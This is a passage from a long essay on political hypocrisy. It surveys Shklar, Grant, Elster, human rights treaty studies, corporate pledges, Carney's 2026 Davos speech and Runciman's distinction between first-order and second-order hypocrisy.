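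Tillyris sets out several versions of this objection before rejecting it. One is that citizens need accurate information to control people in power. Another is that politicians hold power in trust, so they owe the public an account of what they do. A third is that a candidate who misleads voters may get them to choose something they didn't want.

Jones, a later critic of Shklar, adds in *Authenticity in Political Discourse* that representatives make many decisions when the public is absent. Suppose voters can follow one in ten of a senator's decisions. They have to predict the other nine from what they know of her values, and if she only pretends to hold those values, they will predict badly. Jones argues that authenticity is compatible with some concealment and even some deception, but that a politician should not misrepresent the commitments that define her. He concludes that it makes sense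 for the public to criticize hypocrites.

The best reply to both critics is that democracy doesn't need every kind of sincerity. Voters need to know what a minister did with public money, but not whether she likes the colleague she calls her honorable friend. Most of Shklar's favorable examples concern manners and respect, while Thompson's argument is mainly about official conduct. Even Tillyris, who considers hypocrisy a necessary political virtue, grants that it is dangerous when politicians use it to deny abusing public funds.

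This reply works less well against Jones, because a politician's values affect what she does in private meetings. But voters can often predict a hypocrite from her incentives. A senator who privately rejects her party's position on abortion may vote for it for twenty years because she wants to keep her seat. Her supporters have reason to worry when that incentive disappears, for example when she is about to retire or can secretly help block a bill.

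Thompson's other main point, according to the summary of his book, is that we should pay less attention to individual vices in public life and more to institutional ones. Institutional hypocrisy is a gap between an institution's publicly avowed purposes and what it does, and it can exist even if nobody in the institution is a hypocrite. Suppose a legislature sets up a committee to investigate its members' misconduct, and the committee becomes a little more lenient every year. After twenty years it protects nearly everyone, although each person on it sincerely believes he is being fair. Nobody could expose the committee by showing that its members are insincere, but voters would wrongly believe that somebody was checking on their representatives.

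Conversely, a chairman who cheats on his wife may run the committee honestly. Tillyris recalls that when Bill Clinton's affair became public, much of the anger was about his hypocrisy rather than his treatment of his wife. However justified that anger was, it was not evidence of whether the institutions around him were doing what they claimed to do.

Shklar could accept most of this. Hall writes that she wanted to institutionalize suspicion and divide political power, because she expected powerful people to abuse it. Thompson's distinction also supports her complaint that people who hunt for hypocrites worry about the wrong things. But she would have to narrow her praise of hypocrisy, because a committee that only pretends to investigate misconduct weakens liberal democracy, though citizens who hide their contempt for one another may well strengthen it.

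### Grant on dependence

Shklar attributed political hypocrisy mainly to disagreement and inequality. Ruth Grant, who holds that political hypocrisy may be morally necessary, explained it differently. In *Hypocrisy and Integrity* (1997), she argues that hypocrisy can be constructive and that acting strictly on principle can be destructive. In her definition, as Berkowitz quotes it, a hypocrite "pretends to be morally better than he is" for his own advantage.

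Grant takes her main argument from Machiavelli. Political relationships fall between friendship, in which people can trust each other, and enmity, in which they can openly use force, because politicians depend on people whose interests conflict with their own. They compete for goods such as power and honor, which nobody can obtain alone but which seem to shrink when shared. People are also proud and vain, so a politician can't always win their cooperation with a reasonable offer.

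Two party leaders might both want a housing law and both hope to become prime minister, though neither can pass the law alone. If one says openly that she supports it because it will make her famous, her rival has a reason to block it, even though he wants it too. So she talks about families who need homes and praises his statesmanship, and he does the same. Each may suspect the other's motives, but neither has to vote publicly for a law whose stated purpose is to serve a rival's ambition.

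Because this argument depends on ambition and pride, it would apply even to people who agreed about morality. Tillyris thinks Grant should have gone further. He argues that hypocrisy is inescapable because politicians also hold incompatible ideas of the good, which is closer to Shklar's view.

The argument doesn't excuse everything politicians do to get along. An official who takes a bribe also depends on other people and hides his motives. Grant uses Rousseau to distinguish hypocrisy from integrity, and she reads him as much less hostile to compromise than he seemed in 1751. A hypocrite deceives others, and sometimes himself, for private advantage, while a person of integrity never deceives himself and deceives others only for the sake of justice. Berkowitz calls this person a "politic moralist". Rousseau, for example, advised the Poles to reform serfdom gradually instead of abolishing it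 at once. On Grant's account, a reformer who hid from the landowners how far he meant to go could keep his integrity, but an official who gave the same cautious speeches because the landowners paid him would be corrupt.

The distinction is clear enough in theory, but the Polish serfs could not have used it, because they would have heard the same speeches from both men. Rousseau's *Social Contract* gives a more troubling example, a lawgiver who persuades the people to accept just laws by telling them the laws come from the gods. A tyrant could say the same thing about unjust laws. Thompson's objection is stronger against Grant than against Shklar, because the lawgiver deceives the people about the laws themselves.

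Grant's best reply is a test of the deceiver's results. In Berkowitz's summary, manipulation is permissible only when it can make people freer and less dependent than they would otherwise have been. The serfs could eventually apply that test by seeing whether they were free. But they would have to wait, perhaps for decades, and by then a reformer who had deceived them might control the courts and newspapers they needed to judge him.

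Grant's definitions also limit what she has defended. If a hypocrite by definition seeks his own advantage, the politic moralist isn't a hypocrite, and his good deeds are no credit to hypocrisy. That leaves only the self-serving politician to defend, such as the party leader who flatters her rival to advance her own career. Grant would tolerate her because the cooperation might otherwise fail. How much this excuses depends on what the two leaders achieve together, since people planning a fraud also need to flatter one another.

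Berkowitz objects instead that Grant, who says liberals expect too much reason and honesty in politics, overlooks liberals who didn't. John Stuart Mill, for instance, opposed the secret ballot. He hoped that if people had to justify their votes to their neighbors, even selfish voters would need to find a public-spirited reason, and looking for one might push them in the right direction.

### The charge of complacency

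Recent critics on the left have a broader objection to Shklar. In *Ordinary Vices* she introduced the "liberalism of fear", a politics that aims above all to prevent cruelty, especially by governments, and in 1989 she published an essay under that title. Hall reports that Samuel Moyn sees this as a retreat, in which Shklar gave up any hope of radical improvement and wanted only to avoid horrors like those of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Katrina Forrester similarly argues that Shklar reduced political morality to a minimum and so discouraged more ambitious plans to redistribute wealth.

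Shklar's defense of hypocrisy looks like a good example of what they mean. If pretended respect is enough, an employer who despises his cleaner has no reason to change his mind, and he may feel that his good manners excuse him from paying her more.

Hall replies that Shklar's critics mistake her starting point for complacency. Shklar divided political society into the weak and the powerful, and asked how government looks to people who can't defend themselves. Hall argues that this perspective gives many grounds for condemning existing liberal institutions. Shklar also thought that only comfortable people could dismiss the prevention of cruelty as an unambitious aim.

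In *On Negative Politics*, Walzer makes a criticism of Shklar that also helps her defense of hypocrisy. He argues that a politics of avoiding evil always defends something positive as well. Pretended respect is an example. It's hard to explain why an employer should hide his contempt for a cleaner unless she is entitled to be his equal as a citizen. Once we accept this, we have a reason to criticize her wages and working conditions as well as his manners.

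In a second reply, *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance*, Hall and the Mandeville scholar Robin Douglass argue that Shklar's liberalism requires a great deal of ordinary citizens. They find four political virtues in her work, including "rational empathy", the effort to see a victim's situation as if it were one's own without imagining oneself a victim too. Shklar also condemned passive injustice, by which she meant citizens' failure to act when they could prevent a wrong.

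These replies answer the charge that Shklar was content with the world as it was. They don't fully explain how her vigilant citizens can avoid becoming antihypocrites, since both have to compare officials' words with their actions. David Runciman later tried to distinguish tolerable from intolerable hypocrisy. His book on the subject opens by challenging Shklar's view that people overrate the vice, according to *Political Hypocrisy* (2008) in Times Higher Education.

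Shklar's ranking of the vices, which puts cruelty first, suggests a partial answer. When a police chief gives a speech about restraint, a citizen who shares that ranking will want to see the complaints against his officers, and won't care much whether the chief means what he says. An antihypocrite will want to know whether the chief ever beat a suspect himself. Finding out could matter a great deal to that suspect and might end the chief's career, but the next chief could give the same speech and ignore the complaints.

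## Public commitments, treaties and later conduct: theory and evidence since 1986

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster examines when having to argue in public might improve selfish people, as Mill had hoped. He starts from the difference between shopping and voting. A shopper owes nobody a reason for choices that affect only her, but a voter helps choose laws that other people have to obey. Some theorists therefore want public debate to change what citizens want before they vote.

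Elster takes a simplified version of the case for such debate from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and finds two premises in it. The first is that people can't use certain arguments in public. A town councillor who would profit from a road past his own shop can bargain for it, but if he argues for it, he has to say that it will help the town. This constraint changes only what he says. The second premise is that people who keep praising the common good eventually come to care about it. Elster credits this idea to Pascal, who thought that people end up with the preferences they began by faking. Swift had expected the same of churchgoers, and Kant of people in polite company.

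Elster would rather explain this change by saying that someone who keeps using reasons becomes open to them. He is uneasy about one obvious alternative, that people dislike a mismatch between their words and their thoughts and may adjust their thoughts to remove it. A person who comes to value the common good in this way has not been convinced of anything, and resembles the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them.

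Elster then raises seven objections, although he largely sympathizes with the argument. People who debate together may reinforce one another's mistakes. They may also agree only because they conform, so he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. A little debate may also be worse than none. Suppose it persuades two of the three villages that share a fishing ground to limit their catch. The third can take the fish they leave, and the two end up poorer without saving the fish.

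Elster's last objection is more damaging to the idea that public argument purges selfishness. There are usually many ways to serve the common good, and each brings an extra benefit to some group. That group can then adopt an economic theory under which its favorite policy is the only one that will help everybody. Elster's example is the economic thinking of the early Reagan administration. He suspects some wishful thinking among its supporters but doesn't accuse them of lying. If he is right, the need to speak of the common good changed their beliefs about the economy but not their demands.

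### Why selfish speakers moderate their demands

In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French version of a 1995 chapter, Elster assumes that everyone in an assembly is selfish and stays that way, without relying on Pascal's premise. He asks why such people would argue from principle when they could make threats or simply vote.

He gives several reasons why selfish speakers appeal to principle. A speaker who stands on principle looks unlikely to give way, so his opponents may yield, which makes principle especially useful to people too weak to threaten anyone. Legislators can hide a deal between private interests in the language of the public interest. Members with no stake in a question may respond to an impartial argument even if they know the speaker is selfish. Other members may punish open selfishness. And when a majority appeals to fairness, the losers can give in without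 humiliation.

All these reasons depend on somebody being sincere. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, points out that nobody would gain by appealing to the public interest if no one ever cared about it. He thinks a few sincere people may be enough to make many others imitate them. This supports the modest form of the evidential claim.

A selfish speaker has to change his demands as well as his words, because listeners distrust a principle that suits him too well. If the rich propose a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, few people will believe that it will eventually benefit the poor. They do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some of the poor. A cut for the poor alone would pass more easily but bring the rich nothing.

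A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the rich ask for a share s of the tax cut, between 0 and 1, and their chance of success is 1 − s, so that it falls steadily as they ask for more. On average they will get

s(1 − s),

which is greatest when s is one half. People who would like everything therefore ask for half. If listeners are more trusting, and the chance of success is 1 − s², the best request rises to about 58 percent. Hypocrites moderate their demands only as far as other people's suspicion makes them. Shklar wanted citizens to spend less effort on exposing hypocrites, but if Elster is right, a public that stopped suspecting them would lose much of the benefit of their hypocrisy.

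Invoking a principle can constrain a speaker later. A councillor who argued for a road because it would help a poor district will look insincere if he votes against a bus service for the same district. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* quotes Elster's *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) on speakers who choose their principles à la carte and whom others often see as insincere. But Elster notes that a speaker needs consistency to deceive people about his motives, not to persuade them, so an opportunist can still win over listeners who like his current argument.

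Elster concludes that argument tends to produce fairer decisions than bargaining, even when everyone who argues is selfish, because it keeps powerful people from using all their power. He calls this the civilizing force of hypocrisy. He doesn't claim that argument makes decisions more efficient, and he admits that he is speculating.

One of Elster's own examples shows how little fairness may result. In the 1920s Yale University wanted to admit fewer Jewish students, but a recent scandal at Harvard had made an open quota embarrassing. Yale's officials announced instead that they valued geographical diversity, which let them take fewer applicants from New York. The rule fitted their purpose imperfectly, as his theory predicts, since it could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt an atheist from New York. It may have kept out fewer Jewish students than a quota would have, but it gave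 those it kept out much less to protest against.

### Philadelphia, Paris and the costs of an audience

Elster looked for evidence in two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The fifty-five delegates to the Federal Convention met in secret in Philadelphia in 1787. The French Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791 had more than a thousand deputies and debated in front of spectators who constantly interrupted. The French speakers always argued from the public interest, while the Americans mixed excellent discussion with hard bargaining. Southern delegates hardly tried to show that slavery was morally acceptable and instead threatened, successfully, to leave the Union. Elster thinks they might have had to be more restrained in public.

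Publicity did harm in Paris, however. The Assembly usually voted by standing or staying seated. Elster (2007) explains in *The night of August 4, 1789* that roll calls made it easier for the audience to see how each deputy voted. Radical deputies insisted on roll calls, and lists of their opponents' names went round the city. Many deputies then spoke and voted against their convictions, and their pretense, like Franck's speeches, showed only whose power they feared.

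An audience can also make people stubborn. James Madison said later that if the delegates in Philadelphia had committed themselves publicly, they would have felt bound to stand by their first opinions. The pressure for consistency that makes a hypocrite act on his stated principle can therefore also keep an honest person from correcting a mistake. Damele gives an example from Italy's constituent assembly in 1946. Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, had signed a motion for a constitution limited to essential rules, but in a closed commission he partly accepted the view of the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti, who wanted the constitution to set out a political program. This led to a compromise that Damele thinks would have been very difficult in a public session.

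We can't separate the effect of an audience from the other differences between these cases. The Paris assembly had about twenty times as many deputies as the Federal Convention in Philadelphia, and it met with royal troops nearby and crowds in the streets. Secrecy also didn't rule out impartial argument. At the Federal Convention, which met behind closed doors, Elbridge Gerry wanted to prevent new western states from ever outnumbering the Atlantic ones. George Mason argued that the Union should treat new states as equals, even if this turned out to favor them, and his view won.

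Elster is more guarded about publicity in a later chapter, *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*. He still thinks it restrains self-interest, but adds that it can inflame passions. He also notes that people who only imitate concern for the public may not work very hard at it. From 1789, French assemblies published the names of members who missed roll calls, hoping to shame them into attending. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys draws on his experience as a political adviser during the Belgian constitutional negotiations of 2010 and 2011. He grants that an audience can encourage conformity and crowd-pleasing, but says that closed meetings have similar faults and that nobody can show they are less serious there.

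Pascal's premise has less support. *Ritual Deliberation* (Tanasoca and Sass 2019) describes legislators who exchange arguments without expecting to persuade anyone, and reports that parties rarely change their positions because of a parliamentary debate. Members of parliament have to praise the common good throughout their careers. If this gradually made them care about it more, one might expect them to be more open to one another's arguments than they are.

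Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, objects that Elster is too quick to see hypocrisy. Property owners once argued that only people with property were independent enough to vote. This argument served their interests, but some of them probably believed it, and those who did were mistaken rather than hypocritical. Eriksen also thinks Elster leaves the most important thing unexplained. Hypocrites hide their interests behind norms because norms influence people, yet in Elster's theory it isn't rational to act on a norm for its own sake. Elster can reply that his theory requires only that some people act on norms, for whatever reason.

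### The spiral model

A government that signs a treaty against torture is in much the same position as the town councillor, except that its audience includes foreign governments, journalists and its own prisoners. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink called their account of what might happen next the spiral model. They described it in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), a book of case studies of eleven countries, including Chile, Kenya, Indonesia, Morocco and Czechoslovakia.

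The spiral begins when a government represses its opponents and local activists report this to organizations abroad. The government denies the reports and tells foreigners not to interfere. If the pressure continues, it makes tactical concessions. It may release some well-known prisoners, receive a delegation or sign a treaty, usually only to quiet its critics or recover foreign aid. But it has now accepted its critics' standard, and activists at home can organize with a little less danger. The government can no longer call the matter an internal affair, so it has to dispute the facts, punish somebody or promise reform. If the process goes on, it writes the standard into law, and eventually its officials follow it out of habit.

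Czechoslovakia illustrates the middle of the spiral. In 1975 its communist government signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which the Soviet bloc obtained recognition of Europe's borders and promised in return to respect human rights. In 1976 it published two United Nations human rights covenants in its official collection of laws. In January 1977 a group that included the playwright Václav Havel issued Charter 77, which cited these documents and listed the ways the government was breaking them. Frederick Douglass had used the Declaration of Independence in the same way.

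The government answered with arrests and interrogations and stayed in power for almost thirteen more years, then fell within weeks. Elster attributes the timing partly to events in East Germany, because Czechoslovaks only understood that 1968 would not happen again when the Soviet Union failed to intervene there. Many of the people who took over in 1989 had met through Charter 77. The Helsinki promise had given the dissidents a text and a foreign audience, but it hadn't removed the threat of Soviet tanks.

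Other governments kept violating the treaties they had ratified. Tunisia ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988, soon after Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali took power, and his police tortured people until he fled the country in 2011. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink took account of such cases in a second volume, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), arguing that a government is more likely to go from commitment to compliance if it is democratic, controls its own territory and officials, and is vulnerable to outside pressure or cares about its reputation. These conditions are sensible, but they make the model harder to refute, because one can attribute almost any failure to a missing condition.

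### What treaties do to conduct

Statistical studies can include countries that case studies neglect. Oona Hathaway published the first large one, *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, in 2002. She compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the place of women in politics. Countries that had ratified treaties on these matters generally behaved better than those that had not. But once she allowed for other differences, such as wealth and war, ratifiers often had worse records than expected. She found signs that ratification went with better conduct only among full democracies. Her explanation was that a government gets credit for ratifying whether or not it changes anything, which can relieve the pressure on it to reform.

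Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They studied about 150 countries from 1976 to 1999, using a five-level scale of political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Governments that had ratified more human rights treaties did not become less repressive, and by some estimates they became more repressive. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the paradox of empty promises. They also found that repression was lower where citizens belonged to more international nongovernmental organizations. They concluded that governments often sign for show, but that activists can use the standards anyway, sometimes against governments that have not signed.

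If these results are right, the developmental claim fails for many of the states that most need to improve. But the results are hard to interpret, partly because governments choose which treaties to join. James Vreeland showed in 2008 that among dictatorships, those that allow several parties are more likely both to practice torture and to join the Convention against Torture. A dictator who permits no opposition may need to torture fewer people, because nobody dares to oppose him, and he has no opposition parties pressing him to sign. Someone comparing dictatorships would therefore find more torture among the signatories even if signing had caused none of it. Selection can also make treaties look more effective than they are. Norway had little to change when it joined the convention, so its good record is not evidence that the convention works.

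The other problem is that monitors look harder over time. Suppose a country's police torture 1,000 people in a year and human rights organizations hear about one case in five, so they report 200. Twenty years later the police torture 600 people, but the organizations have more investigators, can visit the prisons, and hear about half the cases, so they report 300. Torture has fallen by 40 percent while the reported number has risen by half. A treaty that reduces torture may therefore look harmful, since ratification can bring more cases to light. It may oblige a government to report to a UN committee, and it gives local lawyers a reason to collect complaints.

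Most researchers score countries' respect for human rights from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that both had gradually begun to look in more places and count more acts as abuse. To correct for this, he combined thirteen measures of repression covering the years 1949 to 2010. He let the standard behind the measures based on such annual reports change from year to year, but assumed that it stayed the same for records of mass killings and executions, which historians can revise later. His corrected scores improved over the last decades of the period, while the uncorrected ones were flat. With the corrected scores, the relation between respect for human rights and ratification of the torture convention also changed from negative to positive.

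David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that this result came from Fariss's assumptions. His model gave the most weight to records of killings, so those records largely determined the trend. Cingranelli and Filippov replaced all the data on lesser abuses, including torture, with random numbers and got the same improvement. When they relaxed his assumptions, the improvement disappeared. Governments may well have committed fewer massacres after the 1980s without torturing fewer prisoners. Fariss is still right that one can't compare a report from 1980 with one from 2010 as if both applied the same standard. But his work is a better reason to doubt that treaties made abuses worse than to believe that they reduced them, especially since selection could explain a positive correlation as well as a negative one.

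Beth Simmons dealt with selection more directly in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She distinguished governments that ratify because they mean to comply from those that follow their neighbors and expect no consequences, and she used statistical methods meant to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it. She also examined specific treaties and rights, on subjects such as girls' schooling, child labor and fair trials. Her main finding was that treaties matter most in countries that are partly democratic or becoming democratic. People in stable democracies already have most of the rights in question, and people in stable dictatorships can't safely demand them. In countries between the two, a treaty can put a subject on the government's agenda, give people grounds to sue and encourage them to organize. The torture convention made a difference in these countries but not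 in stable dictatorships.

Japan shows how the first steps can work in a democracy. It signed the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1980 but could not properly ratify it without a law on equality at work. The parliament passed one in 1985, just before ratification. The law only asked employers to try to treat women equally in hiring and promotion, and many of them didn't. In 1997 the parliament prohibited discrimination in both. The convention gave the government a deadline, though women's groups had campaigned for such a law since the 1970s and might eventually have won it anyway.

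In 2013, Yonatan Lupu took another approach to the selection problem. He used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate its willingness to commit itself, then compared governments that were about equally willing. He found that the women's convention improved women's rights, but he found no clear effect for the torture convention or the main covenant on civil and political rights. Governments may find it easier to keep promises about schools and jobs than about interrogations, which take place in secret and which some governments think they need to stay in power.

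Treaties outside human rights have not done much better. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review of 224 studies by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, found that treaties on trade and finance were the main exceptions. Treaties with some means of enforcement did better than the rest. In Elster's terms, a public promise changes little unless somebody can penalize the speaker for breaking it.

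In 2025, five countries on Russia's border gave some evidence that a treaty can constrain governments. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, and Finland had destroyed about a million of them. Fearing a Russian attack, all five gave notice that they were leaving. They could have stayed in the treaty and secretly prepared to lay mines. Presumably they thought their own journalists and courts would find out, or that their allies would object. A government that regards a treaty as empty has no reason to embarrass itself by leaving it. All five are democracies, though, and Hathaway had already found signs that democracies take their treaties more seriously than other states do.

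### Corporate promises

Companies also profess standards they don't meet. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended some of this talk about corporate social responsibility (CSR) in *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013). They argued that announcing an ideal raises expectations as well as describing the company, and that employees and critics can then quote the announcement back to managers. If the public insisted that companies mention only what they had already achieved, managers would aim lower or keep quiet. The three writers therefore thought people should tolerate some difference between words and actions, since it can lead to improvement.

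The argument requires somebody to remember the promise. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) tested this in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, which followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Eighty-eight of them (about 9 percent) missed their targets, and another 320 (31 percent) stopped mentioning them. The press hardly noticed the failures, and investors did not react. Yet the companies had enjoyed better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they first announced their targets.

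About 60 percent of the companies did report success, which is more than a cynic would predict. But some of the targets may have been easy, and in 2020 the pandemic cut emissions whether or not a company had promised anything. Showing that the promises helped would require comparing these companies with similar ones that had made none.

A public pledge is an unreliable sign of good conduct even at the time it is made. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, declared that companies should serve workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the companies whose executives signed had broken environmental and labor laws more often than comparable companies whose executives had not. The executives may have signed to deflect criticism, or companies with bad records may have had more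 reason to aspire to better ones. The companies' later records would test Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen's argument.

### The dispute over the rules-based order

Since 2025 the United States has partly stopped claiming to defend a rules-based international order, in which all states accept the same limits on force and trade. American governments had made that claim for decades, while often breaking the rules themselves. In 2003, for example, the United States asked the UN Security Council to authorize an invasion of Iraq, failed to get the votes and invaded anyway. In January 2025 Marco Rubio, about to become secretary of state, told the Senate that the postwar order was obsolete and that other countries were using it as a weapon against the United States. In January 2026, days after American forces had seized the president of Venezuela, the White House adviser Stephen Miller said on television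 that strength, force and power govern the world.

Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, responded to this change in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He said countries like his had always known the story of the rules-based order was "partially false", because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them and international law applied more or less strictly depending on who was accused. But he said the fiction had been useful, because American power also provided open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. So Canada and others had joined in the rituals and mostly kept quiet about the gap between rhetoric and practice. Carney said this bargain no longer worked.

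Carney took his main image from Havel's 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*. A greengrocer puts a sign in his window that says "Workers of the world, unite!" Neither he nor anyone who passes believes it, but everyone displays such signs to avoid trouble, and their compliance keeps the system going. Carney told companies and countries to take their signs down. He asked the middle powers to stop speaking of the order as though it still worked, to judge allies and rivals by the same standards, and to build new agreements among themselves.

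President Trump replied at Davos the next day that Canada lives because of the United States, and advised Carney to remember this the next time he made a statement. He didn't claim that his country was keeping the rules. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, objected more mildly, saying that she did not quite agree with Carney and would rather talk about alternatives than a rupture.

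Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore argued in *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013) that American power had depended on hypocrisy. Because the United States said that its rules served everyone, other governments could accept its leadership without humiliation, and they had their own reasons to overlook its lapses. Farrell and Finnemore thought that leaks of secret documents were making this hypocrisy harder to sustain, and advised Washington to bring its conduct closer to its words. Elster's theory suggests that professing principles also restrains governments. A government that has to justify an invasion to the Security Council needs a reason that others might accept, and may not find one for everything it wants. A government that openly says it wants another country's oil avoids having to find such a reason, and nobody can accuse it of inconsistency.

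The events of that month don't settle whether open ambition is worse than disguised ambition. Trump had demanded Greenland from Denmark, an ally, and threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing him. Their governments drew together, markets fell, and on 21 January he ruled out force and dropped the tariffs. Rousseau, who preferred an enemy who attacks openly, might have expected this resistance. But Trump had been just as open about wanting Venezuela's oil, and protests changed nothing there. Denmark, unlike Venezuela, had rich allies who could retaliate. Weak states may therefore have the most to lose when powerful ones stop pretending to follow the rules, since appealing to those rules is often their only defense. Such appeals had not been very effective before, however, and they did not protect Iraq.

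Carney's proposal also differs from Miller's candor. Carney said that Canada still believed in sovereignty, human rights and the UN Charter's limits on force. He wanted to keep these rules but stop pretending that everyone followed them. Lukas Gloor recommended the same course to individuals, and it requires a government to admit its own failures as well as other people's. Carney made that difficult for himself four days before the speech, when he announced a trade deal with China in Beijing. China is a one-party state whose shopkeepers resemble the one Havel described, and the deal let in up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff.

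Havel also saw ways to resist besides taking down the sign. In the same essay, he defended Charter 77's practice of appealing to the laws, even though he regarded them as a façade. He argued that the authorities needed this façade to justify themselves to their own officials and to the world, so they could not simply ignore people who insisted that the laws be followed. This method works only on a government that still claims to respect its laws.

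## David Runciman on which political hypocrisy to fear, 2008–2026

Shklar wanted citizens to worry less about hypocrisy but gave them little help in deciding when to worry. David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, took up that question in *Political Hypocrisy*, which he published in 2008 and reissued with an afterword in 2018. He thinks a democracy can't get rid of hypocrisy, so its voters have to choose which hypocrites to put up with. According to The Orwell Foundation's *David Runciman*, he thinks the most dangerous hypocrisy is claiming to have a politics free of hypocrisy.

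Runciman bases his view that hypocrisy is inevitable on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that people need an all-powerful sovereign to keep the peace. The Nation's *Liehards* explains that, on Runciman's reading of Hobbes, a modern ruler has to play both an ordinary person and the only person with real power. A prime minister who talks about football in a factory canteen is playing the ordinary person, though everyone at the table knows she could send their sons to war. She is performing rather than lying, but she would mislead them about her power if she insisted that she never performs.

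Hobbes allowed rulers to dissemble, cheat and lie for the security of the state, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An 'inevitable' part of democratic life*. As Runciman reads him, he was troubled instead by leaders who insist on their own unwavering sincerity. Hobbes did not always judge hypocrites fairly. He raged against the Presbyterians in his history of the English Civil War, and Runciman suspects that he called them hypocrites because he couldn't stand them.

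### First-order and second-order hypocrisy

First-order hypocrisy is Runciman's term for the ordinary kind, in which a politician knowingly pretends to be better than she is. Second-order hypocrisy is pretense about one's own pretending. The politician either believes his own act or knows it is an act and tells the public he never puts one on.

Runciman's examples are Hillary and Bill Clinton. He thought Hillary's public persona in 2008 was plainly artificial, a mixture of personal ambition and pandering to voters, but that she was unlikely to forget this. He thought Bill was more likely to deceive himself because he had limitless faith in his own good heart. Philobiblon's *Reading Political Hypocrisy by David Runciman* quotes the book's conclusion that politicians like Hillary Clinton are less likely to deceive themselves about their own characters than politicians who think they are sincere.

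Runciman draws the distinction from Mandeville, who thought society could run on counterfeit virtue. He also liked Mandeville's practical point that somebody has to fill the offices of state while voters wait for a politician untainted by hypocrisy. Podularity's *Places can’t stand open* (2008) takes its title from this point. A pretense of virtue, however, keeps pride under control only while the pretender remembers that he is proud. A minister who knows that he loves office can watch for moments when this distorts his judgment, but he will stop watching if he comes to believe that he is in politics only to serve.

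Mandeville himself ranked hypocrites by their purpose. In the *Origin of Honour* he contrasted fashionable hypocrites, who go to church because their neighbors do, with malicious ones, who feign piety to win people's trust and cheat them. Both kinds know that they are pretending. A swindler who never believes his own patter is therefore a first-order hypocrite for Runciman and among the worst for Mandeville. Runciman can accept this, since he says only that many kinds of hypocrisy are unavoidable and some desirable, not that every knowing pretense is harmless. But then self-knowledge alone doesn't tell us which hypocrites to fear.

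### From Jefferson to Orwell

The American revolutionaries are a hard test of the idea that self-aware hypocrites do less damage. Runciman contrasts Thomas Paine, who campaigned for complete mental truthfulness, with the much more cunning Thomas Jefferson. Paine died an outcast, and six people came to his funeral, while Jefferson served two terms as president. Runciman thinks that everyone involved in the Revolution was acutely conscious of the contradiction between liberty and slavery. The Nation objects that many committed revolutionaries hardly worried about it. Jefferson certainly did, yet he freed only a handful of the more than six hundred people he owned in his lifetime.

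Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian reformer, disliked courtesies that serve no purpose, such as a Spanish host telling a guest "my house is your house". Kant had approved of such phrases because they deceive nobody. Bentham thought they made hypocrisy automatic, which is a reasonable worry for someone who wants hypocrites to notice what they are doing.

In *John Redwood reviews “Political Hypocrisy” by David Runciman*, Redwood says that Runciman most admires the novelist Anthony Trollope among the Victorians and finds his stories about members of Parliament more penetrating than the philosophers' work. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that concealment was especially important in foreign affairs, when an empire had to fight for the greater good. Allowing this is dangerous because the same people decide what the greater good requires and do the concealing.

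George Orwell hated political humbug but preferred the English variety to what he saw elsewhere. He observed that the English upper classes, however stupid, were willing to get themselves killed in wartime. They took their own playacting seriously, and Runciman thinks this saved the system from the decay that sets in when people perform their roles without believing in them. But if so, believing their own act did some good. Perhaps the difference is that these men risked their lives for their beliefs, whereas a politician can believe in his own good heart without risking anything.

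Runciman also takes from Orwell the idea that fascism is imperialism without the hypocrisy, because fascists are honest about power even though they lie about other things. In *Politics as Theatre*, Riley finds this hard to believe. Fascists claimed to represent a united people while they waged class war on industrial workers, and their leaders were notoriously corrupt. Riley seems right that fascists were hypocrites too, even if they boasted of a cruelty that British officials would have denied.

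### What he keeps from Shklar

Runciman agrees with Shklar that hunting for hypocrisy makes matters worse. He told an interviewer in 2008 that exposing hypocrisy in politics, if anything, increases it. But he doubts that people can follow Shklar's advice to mind it less. Hypocrisy repels people who encounter it themselves, because nobody likes being made a fool of, and it is so common that politicians will always be tempted to point it out in their rivals.

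Runciman would rather direct this dislike of hypocrisy at the right targets. Shklar judged hypocrisy chiefly by comparing it with cruelty, whereas Runciman asks what it does to voters' understanding. *Trump, hypocrisy and lies* (Miller, 2020) quotes the last page of his book, where he writes that hypocrisy can still ruin everything when it "deprives us of our ability to see what is at stake" in politics.

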